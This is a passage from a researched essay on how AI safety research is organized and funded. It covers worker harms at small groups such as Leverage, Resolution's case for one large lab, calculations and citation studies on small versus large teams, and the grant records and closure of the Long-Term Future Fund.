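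If that description is right, members had a reason to stay that was unrelated to rent. Someone who believes that only one organization can save the world will find it very hard to leave, and hard to challenge the person whose theories its plan depends on.

Leverage held its own inquiry and concluded in an April 2022 report that three to five of about 43 members (roughly 7% to 12%) may have had very negative experiences overall, particularly from 2017 to 2019. Members interviewed for the inquiry disagreed with Curzi's overall picture of Leverage, but most thought she was describing her own experience honestly and that some others had had similar experiences.

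In its response, Leverage offered to reimburse employees of any organization in the group for what they had spent on therapy. It acknowledged that experimenting with psychological techniques, as its members had done, could harm people. It also admitted that its information-sharing rules had made ordinary conversations with outsiders harder than it intended. Those rules made it harder for employees to describe their work to a friend and see how the friend reacted, which is one of the simplest checks on an employer.

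Other former members remembered Leverage very differently. One called its intellectual environment the best of their life, found their colleagues kind and respectful, and said the worst part had been hostility from outside, including hate mail. This person also knew at least two people who had bad experiences, and attributed the difference to Leverage's size and decentralization. Another said Leverage had both harmed and helped them but had been good for them overall. They warned that their case might be unusual because they had focused on building an outside company.

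Leverage was investigating itself and had an interest in a mild conclusion, so its acknowledgment that a few members may have fared very badly carries some weight. Its estimate of how many is less reliable. One person wrote that they had never described their bad experiences with Leverage between 2015 and 2017, partly because of nondisclosure agreements and legal threats against people around them.

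### How common is this?

Nonlinear and Leverage are well known because things went wrong there and somebody wrote about it. Nobody has counted the small organizations with equally weak oversight where staff were content, or where unhappy staff left without complaining publicly. These two cases therefore can't show how often such organizations harm their staff. Newcomers also can't easily judge the risk of a particular job, because what funders and other insiders know about an organization often stays private.

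It is hard to calculate a complaint rate even for Nonlinear, because the rate depends on whether short-term contractors and volunteers are counted. Two complaints among 21 workers would be about 10%. Brennan could confirm 12 to 14 workers, and Pace's count of about seven would make the rate closer to 30%. Pace listed only two employees who worked with the founders in person, and they were the two who complained. Good reviews from remote workers are weak evidence of what it was like to depend on the founders for a home.

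Large organizations also treat people badly. FTX, the cryptocurrency company whose founder went to prison for fraud, was much bigger than Nonlinear. Anthropic and OpenAI had made employees sign non-disparagement clauses, which restrict what they can say about the company, so Pace couldn't be sure how frightened people there were and was less confident in his comparison with other employers. But an employee who falls out with a manager at a large company normally still has a home, some savings and a record of having worked there, and can often move to another team.

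## Does the field lose by spreading its people over many small groups?

Large organizations may be safer employers, but that doesn't mean they do better research. The question matters for newcomers because a grant that lets one of them found a group also draws a few people away from existing groups.

A small group can choose one idea and keep at it, since no director will move the group to something more urgent. A group of five can also change an experiment the same afternoon. If many such groups start from different ideas, one group's mistake doesn't spoil the others' work, and the field tries more things.

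A large organization gets more use out of resources that several teams can share. Its engineers can build one system for running experiments, its security staff can protect every team's work, and a researcher who gets stuck can ask someone down the corridor. Ten groups of five people must each provide these things for themselves or do without. They also need ten people who can manage a group and raise money.

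### Ten small chances

Suppose ten groups pursue ten unrelated ideas, and each has a 3% chance of solving some important problem. The chance that all ten fail is 0.97 to the tenth power, or 74%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. If the groups merged and worked on a single idea, they would need more than a 26% chance of success to do better, almost nine times the chance of one small group.

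Merging small groups doesn't always raise the chance of success. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 3% chance of solving a problem, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. If the chance of success rose in proportion to staff, a merged group would do slightly better, at 30%. But extra people often add less than the first few did. Redwood's small team, for instance, did better than its earlier, larger one. Merging helps more when a problem has a threshold. If researchers can test an idea only on a system that costs $20 million, one group with $20 million has some chance of success, while ten groups with $2 million each have none.

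The 26% also depends on the groups failing for unrelated reasons. If all ten rely on the same assumption, for instance that methods which work on today's AI models will keep working on far more capable ones, then all ten fail if it is false. The table below keeps each group's overall chance of success at 3% and changes only how likely the shared assumption is to be true.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each group's chance if it is true | Chance of at least one success |
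|---|---|---|
| Certain | 3% | 26% |
| 1 in 3 | 9% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 in 100 | 100% | 3% |

In the last row, ten groups are worth no more than one. In the row above it, a merged group would need only a little over three times a small group's chance to match the ten.

Relying on one funder can also lower the 26% chance that at least one group succeeds, probably more because of how the funder chooses groups than because it might withdraw. If one funder supports all ten groups and has a one-in-five chance of withdrawing before any of them succeeds, the 26% falls to 21%. With ten separate funders, each with a one-in-five chance of withdrawing, it would still fall to 22%. But if a single funder prefers ideas it already finds plausible, the ten groups may be working on only four distinct ideas. If groups with the same idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success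 is then 11%. A commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* observed that anyone in AI safety who wants to grow a lot depends mostly on Coefficient Giving.

The ten groups are also unlikely to be equally good. Suppose experienced research leads run three of them, each with a 3% chance of success, and beginners run the other seven, each with a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then 12%, compared with 9% for the three experienced groups alone. The field would have done equally well if the beginners and their staff had joined the experienced teams and raised each team's chance to just over 4%. So inexperienced founders add to the field's chances mainly when existing teams have no room for them.

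All these calculations count a partial result as a failure, but the founders of Resolution think a large organization can use partial results.

### Resolution's case for a large organization

Resolution started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applied a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, heads the research. Resolution said in its founding announcement that it planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many in Berkeley, and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving has since granted it $160 million.

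The founders want good reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will behave well in situations nobody can test beforehand. They don't know of any approach that is highly likely to provide such reasons, so they chose a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, all of which could fail. People usually use this reasoning to argue for having many groups, but the founders applied it within one employer.

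The founders' main reason for a single employer is that colleagues exchange ideas more often. If superintelligence arrives in three years, organizations that share ideas every six months would have six exchanges, while colleagues who talk every month would have 36. The founders offer the six-month interval as an illustration and haven't measured it. Researchers at different organizations can read each other's drafts or share an office, as Redwood's staff did with several other groups. But people seldom write up half-formed ideas for outsiders, and colleagues in the same building hear those ideas first.

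The founders' main example is their own work. Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in a model's training to change its behavior, but it can't show which behavior to aim for. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, might supply the aim, but its designers need to know what models are likely to learn. Debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, has a similar gap. A mathematician might prove that the best strategies in a debate are safe, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never leads models to those strategies. Learning theory could help show whether it does. In both examples, a partial answer in one area makes a partial answer in another more valuable, provided that somebody notices the connection.

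Security is another reason to bring researchers together in one organization. AI companies may keep their strongest models from the public for long periods, and may be unwilling or unable to share them with an outside group that lacks strong protection against theft. One organization can pay for that protection once for all its teams. Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of its research, which takes a lot of engineering and computing. The founders think this is hard for small nonprofits.

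The last reason Resolution's founders give, which they call crass, is that they expect one large organization to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps over a billion, more easily than a collection of small ones could. They are probably right, but that doesn't show that the money does more good in one place. If donors favor the large organization, small groups will find it harder to raise money whatever the quality of their work. The founders promised to speak up for smaller organizations with funders. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant includes a small budget for funding outside researchers and infrastructure that the whole field uses.

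These reasons apply most strongly to teams that need the strongest models and a lot of computing power. A theorist who mainly needs time and two good critics gains much less from a security department.

#### Keeping the bets different

A single organization can easily lose the variety it set out to protect, because people who talk every day come to share assumptions. Frequent contact may raise each team's chance of success but also make the teams more likely to fail together, as in the lower rows of the table.

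Resolution's answer is a federated structure in which a handful of research directors report to Irving and each have substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring in their own area. The founders hope this will keep the focus and strong opinions of a small team without much time spent on coordination.

The agent foundations team, which looks for new theory to explain how minds work, is one example of the disagreement Resolution allows. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that he and his four colleagues don't mean to endorse everything else Resolution does. He had worried that its work on automating research might help make AI more capable, though his best guess is that it will avoid this. He also thinks most AI safety work, including his own team's, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing the race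 toward it is generally more important.

An organization that recruits people with these views evidently tolerates dissent. It will face a harder test when two directors want the same computing budget and Irving has to choose between them. Ten separate groups would not depend on one person's judgment in that way, though they might if they all had the same funder.

Resolution's founders had considered joining an AI company instead, but decided against it partly because they think safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely experimental, as urgent work on current models draws people in. They admit that the same could happen to them. Irving told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have versions of the same plan of training models to have a good character, using some form of scalable oversight,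 and monitoring the models closely, though they differ a good deal in how they carry it out. Irving was recruiting at the time, so he had an interest in making the companies' work look crowded. But if his description is roughly right, three very large employers have produced fewer distinct strategies than their size would suggest.

Irving also told Reed that safety researchers at the companies tend to overestimate how much their own project would suffer if they left. Each thinks they are the only person pursuing a particular agenda, when the company would probably continue some of the work. Founders can also overestimate how much their ideas depend on them, and may then start a group that the field didn't need.

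#### Who gets left out

Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers who could join a founding team are already scarce, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. If it hires someone who would otherwise have led a good small group, the field gets a stronger large organization but loses the group. That loss will go unrecorded, because nobody can observe groups that never started.

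In June 2026 the founders also had no plans to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentorship. They wrote that this might reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, which they would regret because healthy sciences have usually had close ties between generations. They asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-style positions for younger people with their own agendas.

Concentrating researchers in a large organization has a drawback if it hires only people who are already trained. It has more people able to train research leads than a small organization does, but juniors must find supervision among the people it didn't hire. Some won't find any and will start on their own. A merger of experienced groups could therefore push more newcomers into independence too soon, even though it reduces the number of organizations. The policy may be temporary, since Gillen's team plans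 to hire interns and junior researchers once it has recruited more experienced people.

### Do new groups explore or imitate?

Many small groups give the field variety only if they try different things, and one commenter under Kidd's essay complained that new founders mostly don't. The commenter argued that the reason to found an organization is that everybody else is neglecting a problem, so it makes little sense to start another interpretability group or another company that tests models for dangerous abilities. The commenter blamed the usual advice to founders, which is to join an incubator, pass a pitch around, ask for feedback and answer funders' calls for proposals. All of these steps lead founders back to what people already believe, so they won't reveal a problem that those people have overlooked.

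Kidd replied that, in his experience, discussing pitches does reveal gaps, and that many founders and funders have long lists of things they want somebody to build. Such lists are a good source of useful tools and services but a poor source of new research agendas, because somebody has to think of an agenda before anyone can list it.

A second group that repeats an experiment may find that the first result was wrong, and a beginner learns a lot by copying good work, which is why Marius Hobbhahn was happy for new groups to start that way. But while a group is imitating others, its chances are closely tied to theirs, so it adds much less than a tenth of the 26%.

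In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn also argued that the field can spread its people out first and gather them later, because the best researchers can choose to work together once it is clearer who they are. This has happened with at least two researchers, Jesse Hoogland and Kaarel Hänni, who are both now at Resolution. Hobbhahn had named their projects as examples of promising work that he would have given more than $500,000 for a year if he had had the money. Two cases that he had already picked out aren't enough to tell how often spreading out first works, but they do show that people who start early in small groups can still come together later.

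Newcomers also have personal reasons to imitate. After visiting a recent MATS poster session, one mentor wrote that a large majority of the projects looked fairly shallow, and that few seemed to be heading toward a deep understanding of how intelligence works. The mentor partly blamed incentives, because even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that others can easily recognize as an achievement. For the next group, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole program without producing much. A new organization with a one-year grant would find it hard to let its people work that way.

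#### Refine

Conjecture's incubator Refine tried to produce new research agendas directly. When Conjecture announced the program in 2022, it argued that the field needed far more approaches to the theory of alignment, and that the available mentors and feedback clustered around a few existing ones. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Refine, and five people took part between August and October that year. They got a little teaching and a lot of feedback on their ideas.

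In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Adam Shimi, who ran the program, scored it zero out of five because no participant had come up with an agenda radically different from established approaches. Two were pursuing their own research bets, one was still working out a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

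Shimi traced part of the failure to recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, so the applicants resembled one another and the people already in the field. He had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start at once and who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes, and bear the strains of independent research. Each of the five participants needed to improve in at least one of these areas. During the program, he had mostly discussed two of his own ideas with the participants and commented on theirs. He came to think he should have begun with a broad tour of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in theories of alignment.

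Refine's participants did benefit. They published about 25 posts, several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem well, and all five said they would highly recommend the program. Someone who had discussed Refine with Shimi considered his verdict harsh, arguing that even a perfectly run program would rarely produce a new direction and that three months was clearly too short.

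The numbers support that objection. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be very high, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Refine therefore shows little about whether newcomers can develop new agendas. It is better evidence about recruitment, since a program that draws on the same few communities as everyone else will probably get similar people with similar ideas, even if it urges them to be original.

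By the end, Shimi doubted the goal as well. He thought that training people who might find new directions left the hard question of what alignment requires to the next generation. That could be right, he thought, if there was plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he did have ideas and wanted to work on them. Kidd still recommends incubators like Refine. In 2026 AFFINE held a retreat with a similar aim, where participants taught one another and looked for new ways of framing the alignment problem.

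### Do small teams do more original research?

The best-known evidence for small teams comes from citations. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published the final version in 2019.

They wanted to distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one, so they looked at how later papers cite a given paper. If later papers cite it and ignore the older works it drew on, it has displaced those works and counts as disruptive. If they cite it together with those works, it counts as developing them. The score is

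D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Small teams drew on older and less popular ideas, and other researchers took longer to notice their work. Small and large teams study different things, which explains part of the difference. But nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and allowed for the subject.

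Wu and colleagues found that among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This should worry anyone who hopes that grants will produce original work. The researchers suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that a small team may lose flexibility once it has promised a funder a particular project.

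#### The dispute over the measure

Other researchers soon questioned the score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli controlled for the length of papers' reference lists and how often the papers were cited, and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive when citations were counted over five years. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result, but found that small teams were again more disruptive with ten years or more of citations. They concluded that small teams' best work needs a decade or longer to be recognized.

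Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, think the effect comes largely from reference lists. Larger teams cite more works, and a longer list automatically lowers the disruption score. Suppose 40 later papers cite only the paper in question, 10 cite both it and one of its references, and 50 cite only its references. The score is (40 − 10) / 100, or 0.3. Now suppose the paper had twice as many references. Perhaps 10 of the 40 papers also cite one of the added works, and another 50 papers cite only the references. The score drops to (30 − 20) / 150, or 0.07, although the research is the same.

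To remove this effect, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. The larger teams' papers then scored as more disruptive, whether Huang and Xie counted citations over two years, thirty years or without limit, so a short citation period can't be the explanation. But random deletion may favor large teams. A solo author with ten references has probably listed the ten works that mattered most, while the ten left from a team's list of thirty will include some minor ones, which later researchers have less reason to cite. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain, and they treat the test as a check on the measure, not as proof of cause and effect.

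They also built a new score, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. Disruption by this score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the new score on six collections of celebrated research, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. It ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. The old score did so 26% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

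That seriously weakens the case for the old score, but the new one may partly measure popularity. Suppose 100 papers cite a reference. A paper with 1,000 citations, 50 of them from papers that also cite the reference, scores 0.86 against it. A paper with five citations, two of them from such papers, scores 0.01, even if its idea was just as new. Celebrated papers and papers by large teams have many citations. Huang and Xie showed that the length of reference lists can't explain their result, but that doesn't rule out popularity.

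The claim that small teams are more disruptive is now too doubtful to support a funding policy, and the opposite claim isn't well established either. The small-team claim would be hard to apply to alignment even if it were well supported. Computing and engineering were the consistent exceptions in Wu and colleagues' own results, probably because the data covered journals and these fields publish mostly at conferences, as many alignment researchers do.

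All of these studies also count how many authors a paper has, not how many people their employers have. An organization of 80 can publish two-author papers, and researchers at five tiny organizations can write a paper together. Even if small teams were clearly more original, Resolution could get the benefit by keeping its teams small.

### Is it better to spread research money?

Research on grants bears more directly on the choice between one large bet and many small ones. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined how scientists' impact changes with their funding. It estimated that the best article by a researcher with twice the average grant would get 58% more citations than the best article by a researcher with an average grant. But the same money could fund two average researchers, and the better-funded researcher's best article would get 14% fewer citations than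 the best article from the pair. Two small grants also produced 20% more high-impact articles than one large grant. Individual results vary so much that funding a second researcher is worth more than doubling the first one's grant.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) reached a similar conclusion. Researchers with more money published more, but each extra dollar added less, and their average citations per paper soon stopped rising. Mongeon and his co-authors argue that the number of people at work matters more than how much money each one has, and that funding more people gives more of them a chance at a lucky discovery.

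A study of Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences, *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023), comes closest to addressing the question of newcomers. Individual researchers with larger grants opened up more new topics, but the smallest grants produced the most new topics per unit of funding. Grant programs that gave smaller sums to a wide range of people without outstanding records also did better by this measure. This supports funding people before they have proved themselves, as long as the grants are small.

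The case for concentration, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) sets out, is that a small share of scientists produce most of the important work and that past performance predicts future performance fairly well. Large centers can also share expensive equipment and bring together enough people for ideas to combine, which small groups often fail to do. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (2022) also mentions economies of scale. But in *Science policies*, evolutionary biologists argue that the case from past performance is shaky, and that large grants make sense mainly when a breakthrough needs a lot of money.

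Resolution's argument is most convincing for alignment research that needs a great deal of money. Experiments on the strongest models need computing and security that a $300,000 grant can't buy. Much other alignment research can be done with less, and for that work the evidence favors a larger number of smaller grants.

However, a small grant to a scientist differs from a small grant to a new organization. Scientists with modest grants usually work at universities, which already provide an office, a payroll, and colleagues who will point out a bad idea. A new alignment group has to provide all of that itself. Suppose ten new organizations share $10 million and each spends $300,000 on rent, administration and legal work. That leaves $7 million for research. A single organization with the same $10 million that spends $1 million on those things has $9 million left, which it can still divide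 among ten teams. The studies of grants therefore support funding many people with different ideas, but they give little reason to have each of them found an organization.

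## What have funders learned from these grants?

For nine years, the Long-Term Future Fund did roughly what those studies of research grants recommend, giving small sums to many people, often without asking them to found anything. EA Funds, the program that ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. The main attempt to find out what became of the grantees covers only 23 grants, although a record this long should show whether backing newcomers works. Most of what funders believe about the rest comes from the impressions of people who were busy reviewing new applications.

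### The Long-Term Future Fund

The fund grew quickly after 2020. Its former chair, Asya Bergal (2023), reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 between March 2022 and March 2023. The share of applications that succeeded rose from 16% to 30%, even though the number of applications roughly quadrupled.

The fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund's managers recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million. Money was plentiful for most of 2022, partly because of FTX. When it ran short at the end of the year, the managers raised their bar, and by their own ratings 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new one. They accepted 37% of applications in those sixteen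 months. In the next eleven months, they accepted 19% and paid out $5.4 million to 141 grantees (*May 2023 to March 2024*; Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Whether a newcomer could afford to work independently evidently depended a good deal on when they applied.

Besides alignment research, this money paid for a prediction-market website and meetups for readers of a blog. In *A qualitative case for LTFF*, a fundraising appeal from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the fund's managers estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten years of one person's work, divided between independent research and career changes. At that rate, the $14 million that Redwood's own operations had received by early 2023 would have paid for about 140 years of such work.

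The managers had little time to follow up. Most worked three to ten hours a week on the fund alongside other demanding jobs. By default, only one of them looked closely at an application before the chair gave a second opinion. Bergal writes that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She stopped requiring detailed public reports because she thought the time was better spent making more good grants. This was reasonable for a fund with a queue of applicants, but it left the fund and everyone else with less to learn from.

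### Sempere's review of 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed the results of grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, contacted a few, and judged whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

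| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. If all six grants in the last row succeeded too, the rate would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, a little below what his table implies. He first found this rate disappointing, then thought it might be about right for a fund that practices hits-based giving.

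The grants he could learn least about were the largest on average, at $48,000, compared with $30,000 for those that did better than expected. He first assumed that a lack of information meant a grant had failed, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

These ratings depend on what the fund had hoped for, so a grantee who meets a modest goal scores better than one who half achieves an ambitious one. The table also wouldn't show whether one grant did more good than the other 22 together. The sample is too mixed to support more than a few conclusions about newcomers to alignment research. The two grants Sempere discussed publicly went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and to a community center in Moscow.

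Sempere's most relevant observation is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do "seem to have done significantly better". He meant this loosely and didn't publish a breakdown. A quick web search is also likely to make experienced people look more successful, because they have websites and readers and know how to publish. Still, the observation is plausible, and it concerns practice at a particular task, not age or job titles. Sempere took it to suggest that people should pursue a direction unpaid and get paid once they've shown they can do it. He acknowledged that this has drawbacks, and Richard Möhn's four years show how serious they can be.

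When a reader asked which kinds of grant had gone well, Sempere said that individuals had done better than organizations, though there were few organizations. Researchers with well-defined plans had also done better than those without, but he admitted that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed. Anyone judging a grant afterward faces this problem, and funders can avoid it by rating the plan before the results come in.

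He kept his assessments of individual grantees private, except for the two examples, because a mistaken assessment could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. Some of the fund's managers read the assessments and found them at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review.

In *Review of past grants* (2024), a critic looked through EA Funds' grants database for results. One grant gave $100,000 to a company making a video game about an AI safety problem, but almost two years later the critic could find no mention of the game online. A commenter pointed out that the fund had approved the grant when money was most abundant, and warned donors that nobody can analyze such grants as rigorously as the best global health charities are analyzed. That is true, but checking whether the company made the game requires much less rigor.

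### What the managers' own reports add

The managers' published reports give much more detail about why they made a grant than about what came of it. They are most useful where a manager wrote about the same person several times.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, is a good example. The fund gave him $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, then approved $220,000 for a year of full-time work. Bergal and colleagues report that Oliver Habryka, the manager responsible, strongly disagreed with the research directions Turner kept choosing. But Habryka thought these grants were probably among the fund's best recent ones, because Turner had found more of interest than he expected, which showed that Habryka had been at least partly wrong. The early grants were small enough that the fund would have lost little money if it had been wrong about Turner.

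Habryka had much less evidence about Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of alignment and received $100,000. He had engaged relatively little with her main work, and nobody else had been able to explain it to him in a straightforward way, so he relied on references and her contributions to other discussions. For work this technical, even a funder who follows the field closely may have to judge the person by reputation, which a newcomer doesn't have.

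In their next report, Zhang and colleagues included outcomes for some grants they found interesting. One $1,500 grant paid for computing for Joshua Clymer's first technical project in AI safety, which led to a published paper and benchmark. Another provided $40,680 toward a master's degree for Gabriel Mukobi, who had led Stanford's AI alignment group. The managers thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at choosing directions and motivating himself. They also thought a master's was less risky than independent research, because universities offer more social support and better protection for mental health. During the grant, Mukobi produced several publications, and four of the six PhD programs he applied to accepted him.

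Both grants seem to have gone well, and neither required a beginner to work without an institution for long, since Clymer's was tiny and Mukobi was at a university. However, the managers chose which grants to highlight, so these cases can't show how often a small grant to a newcomer works.

Sometimes the managers couldn't agree on how valuable a success was. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, counted research on sparse autoencoders, a way of separating a model's internal activity into more understandable parts, among the most meaningful advances of 2023. Anthropic and independent researchers supported by the fund had each done some of this research. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that only Anthropic's work had given others enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the expertise to settle it. He also felt shaky about the $200,000 grant to the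 prediction-market website when he made it, later felt "really good" about it, and by June 2023 was more confused about its value.

The fund generally leaned toward making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. Zhang argues that funding based on individual excitement leads to more big successes than funding based on consensus. The policy may be right, but the fund didn't publish a comparison of the grants one manager loved with those everyone mildly liked, which would be needed to test it.

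Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reviewed the fund from outside and recommended it in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). It thought the applicants were good and the basic selection process sound, and it knew of no clearly better option. It also wanted the fund to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster. The review covered how the fund chose grants, and Giving What We Can spent only about ten working days on each organization it assessed.

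### Why the fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it at the end, gave several reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had started making many of the same kinds of grants, and the managers thought they could do more good elsewhere. Parikh also found that some of the grants that excited him most, including grants to individuals, took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity hosting the fund. Over time, he had begun to consider only grants the host could easily handle.

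Parikh thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, so a new team shouldn't inherit its name. That means much of what the fund learned will leave with those people, although he will advise the successor. When Giving What We Can published *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it had asked eight possible grantmakers whether it could evaluate them. Only one was ready to be evaluated, and it funds work on nuclear weapons.

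The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff and usually gives less than $150,000. EA Funds argues that organizations are scarcer than money, and that more people will try to found one if early funding is reliable. It expects most of these grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. So the new fund is encouraging founders before anyone has worked out how its predecessor's grantees fared. It promises quarterly public reports that include impact assessments, with the first expected by the end of 2026.

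### What one funder knows and another doesn't

Having many funders protects newcomers from one person's bad judgment, but it also creates adverse selection, in which proposals that informed funders have refused make up a larger share of those left for other funders.

Suppose 100 people apply for grants, and 30 of their projects are good. The first funder accepts 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad, so it supports 24 good projects and 14 bad. Of the 62 it rejects, six are good. A second funder with equally sound judgment then chooses from those 62 and accepts about five good projects and eleven bad. Its success rate is 30%, compared with the first funder's 63%, only because it chose second.

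Zhang has described cases from his time at the Long-Term Future Fund, with some details altered to protect applicants. In one, an academic proposed a line of safety research that looked new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Zhang it was already common there. In another, a promising applicant had received a research grant before, produced nothing, and never explained why. Another funder warned him about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. When he looked into rumors about applicants, he sometimes found credible evidence of faked data, plagiarism or harm to colleagues. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection on his list was that the fund had paid for the person's earlier work and found the results mediocre.

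A new donor would see none of this in the application. Zhang thinks it is often unwise or unethical to publish the reasons for a rejection, since they may include private information and publishing them would discourage good people from applying. Some donors had backed projects because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would fund them, when it had already rejected those projects.

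But caution can also be a mistake. Zhang once hesitated over some minor worries about an applicant. Another funder paid for the project without checking them, as far as Zhang could tell, and none of the worries came true.

Manifund was unconvinced that it should spend much effort avoiding adverse selection. The platform gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion, a model called regranting that it adopted from FTX's charitable fund in 2023. In a reply to Zhang, a member of its team compared regranting to investing in very young companies. Such an investor, they argued, should worry most about missing the one company that returns a thousandfold, and can accept paying for 99 failures to avoid that.

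The reply gave an example in which one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing. Funding everything yields +600, while a careful funder who avoids all the harmful projects but has only a 50% chance of spotting the great one gets +500 on average. If instead two projects are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding everything yields −1,000, while the careful funder gets +1,000 on average. Manifund's correspondent believed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm.

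That is probably true of solo researchers, who rarely have the means to do much damage, but less clearly true of organizations with staff. An applicant who has mistreated colleagues can do so again with the next funder's money, and the junior people who take the jobs will know even less about the applicant's past than the funder did. Manifund's attitude makes sense for small research grants, but a seed grant that will pay other people's salaries warrants a few calls to earlier funders.

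Sharing applications also helps funders avoid unknowingly backing projects that others have rejected, though it may make their mistakes more similar. With applicants' permission, EA Funds passed nearly all its applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same projects and split the cost.

### Coefficient Giving's change of pace

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, began more cautiously, setting a higher bar for would-be founders. Ajeya Cotra wrote in her 2023 reply to *There should be more AI safety orgs* that it did so because seed grants, particularly to "younger and less experienced founders", often bring complications that grants for academic research or career changes don't.

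Cotra didn't say what the complications were or how often they arose, so her statement is an impression, though she was well placed to form one. Her statement also partly reflects a shortage of staff, since she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical research. Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on seeding research groups, so each proposal needed a lot of thought. She said she was very uncertain about the question and could imagine changing her mind.

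The Long-Term Future Fund had similar priorities. Zhang wrote in the same discussion that even if the fund raised twice as much money, it would probably support more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations. So in 2023 both funders were more willing to pay a newcomer to study or do research than to start an organization.

Three years later, staff time is still scarce at Coefficient Giving, but its spending has grown rapidly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

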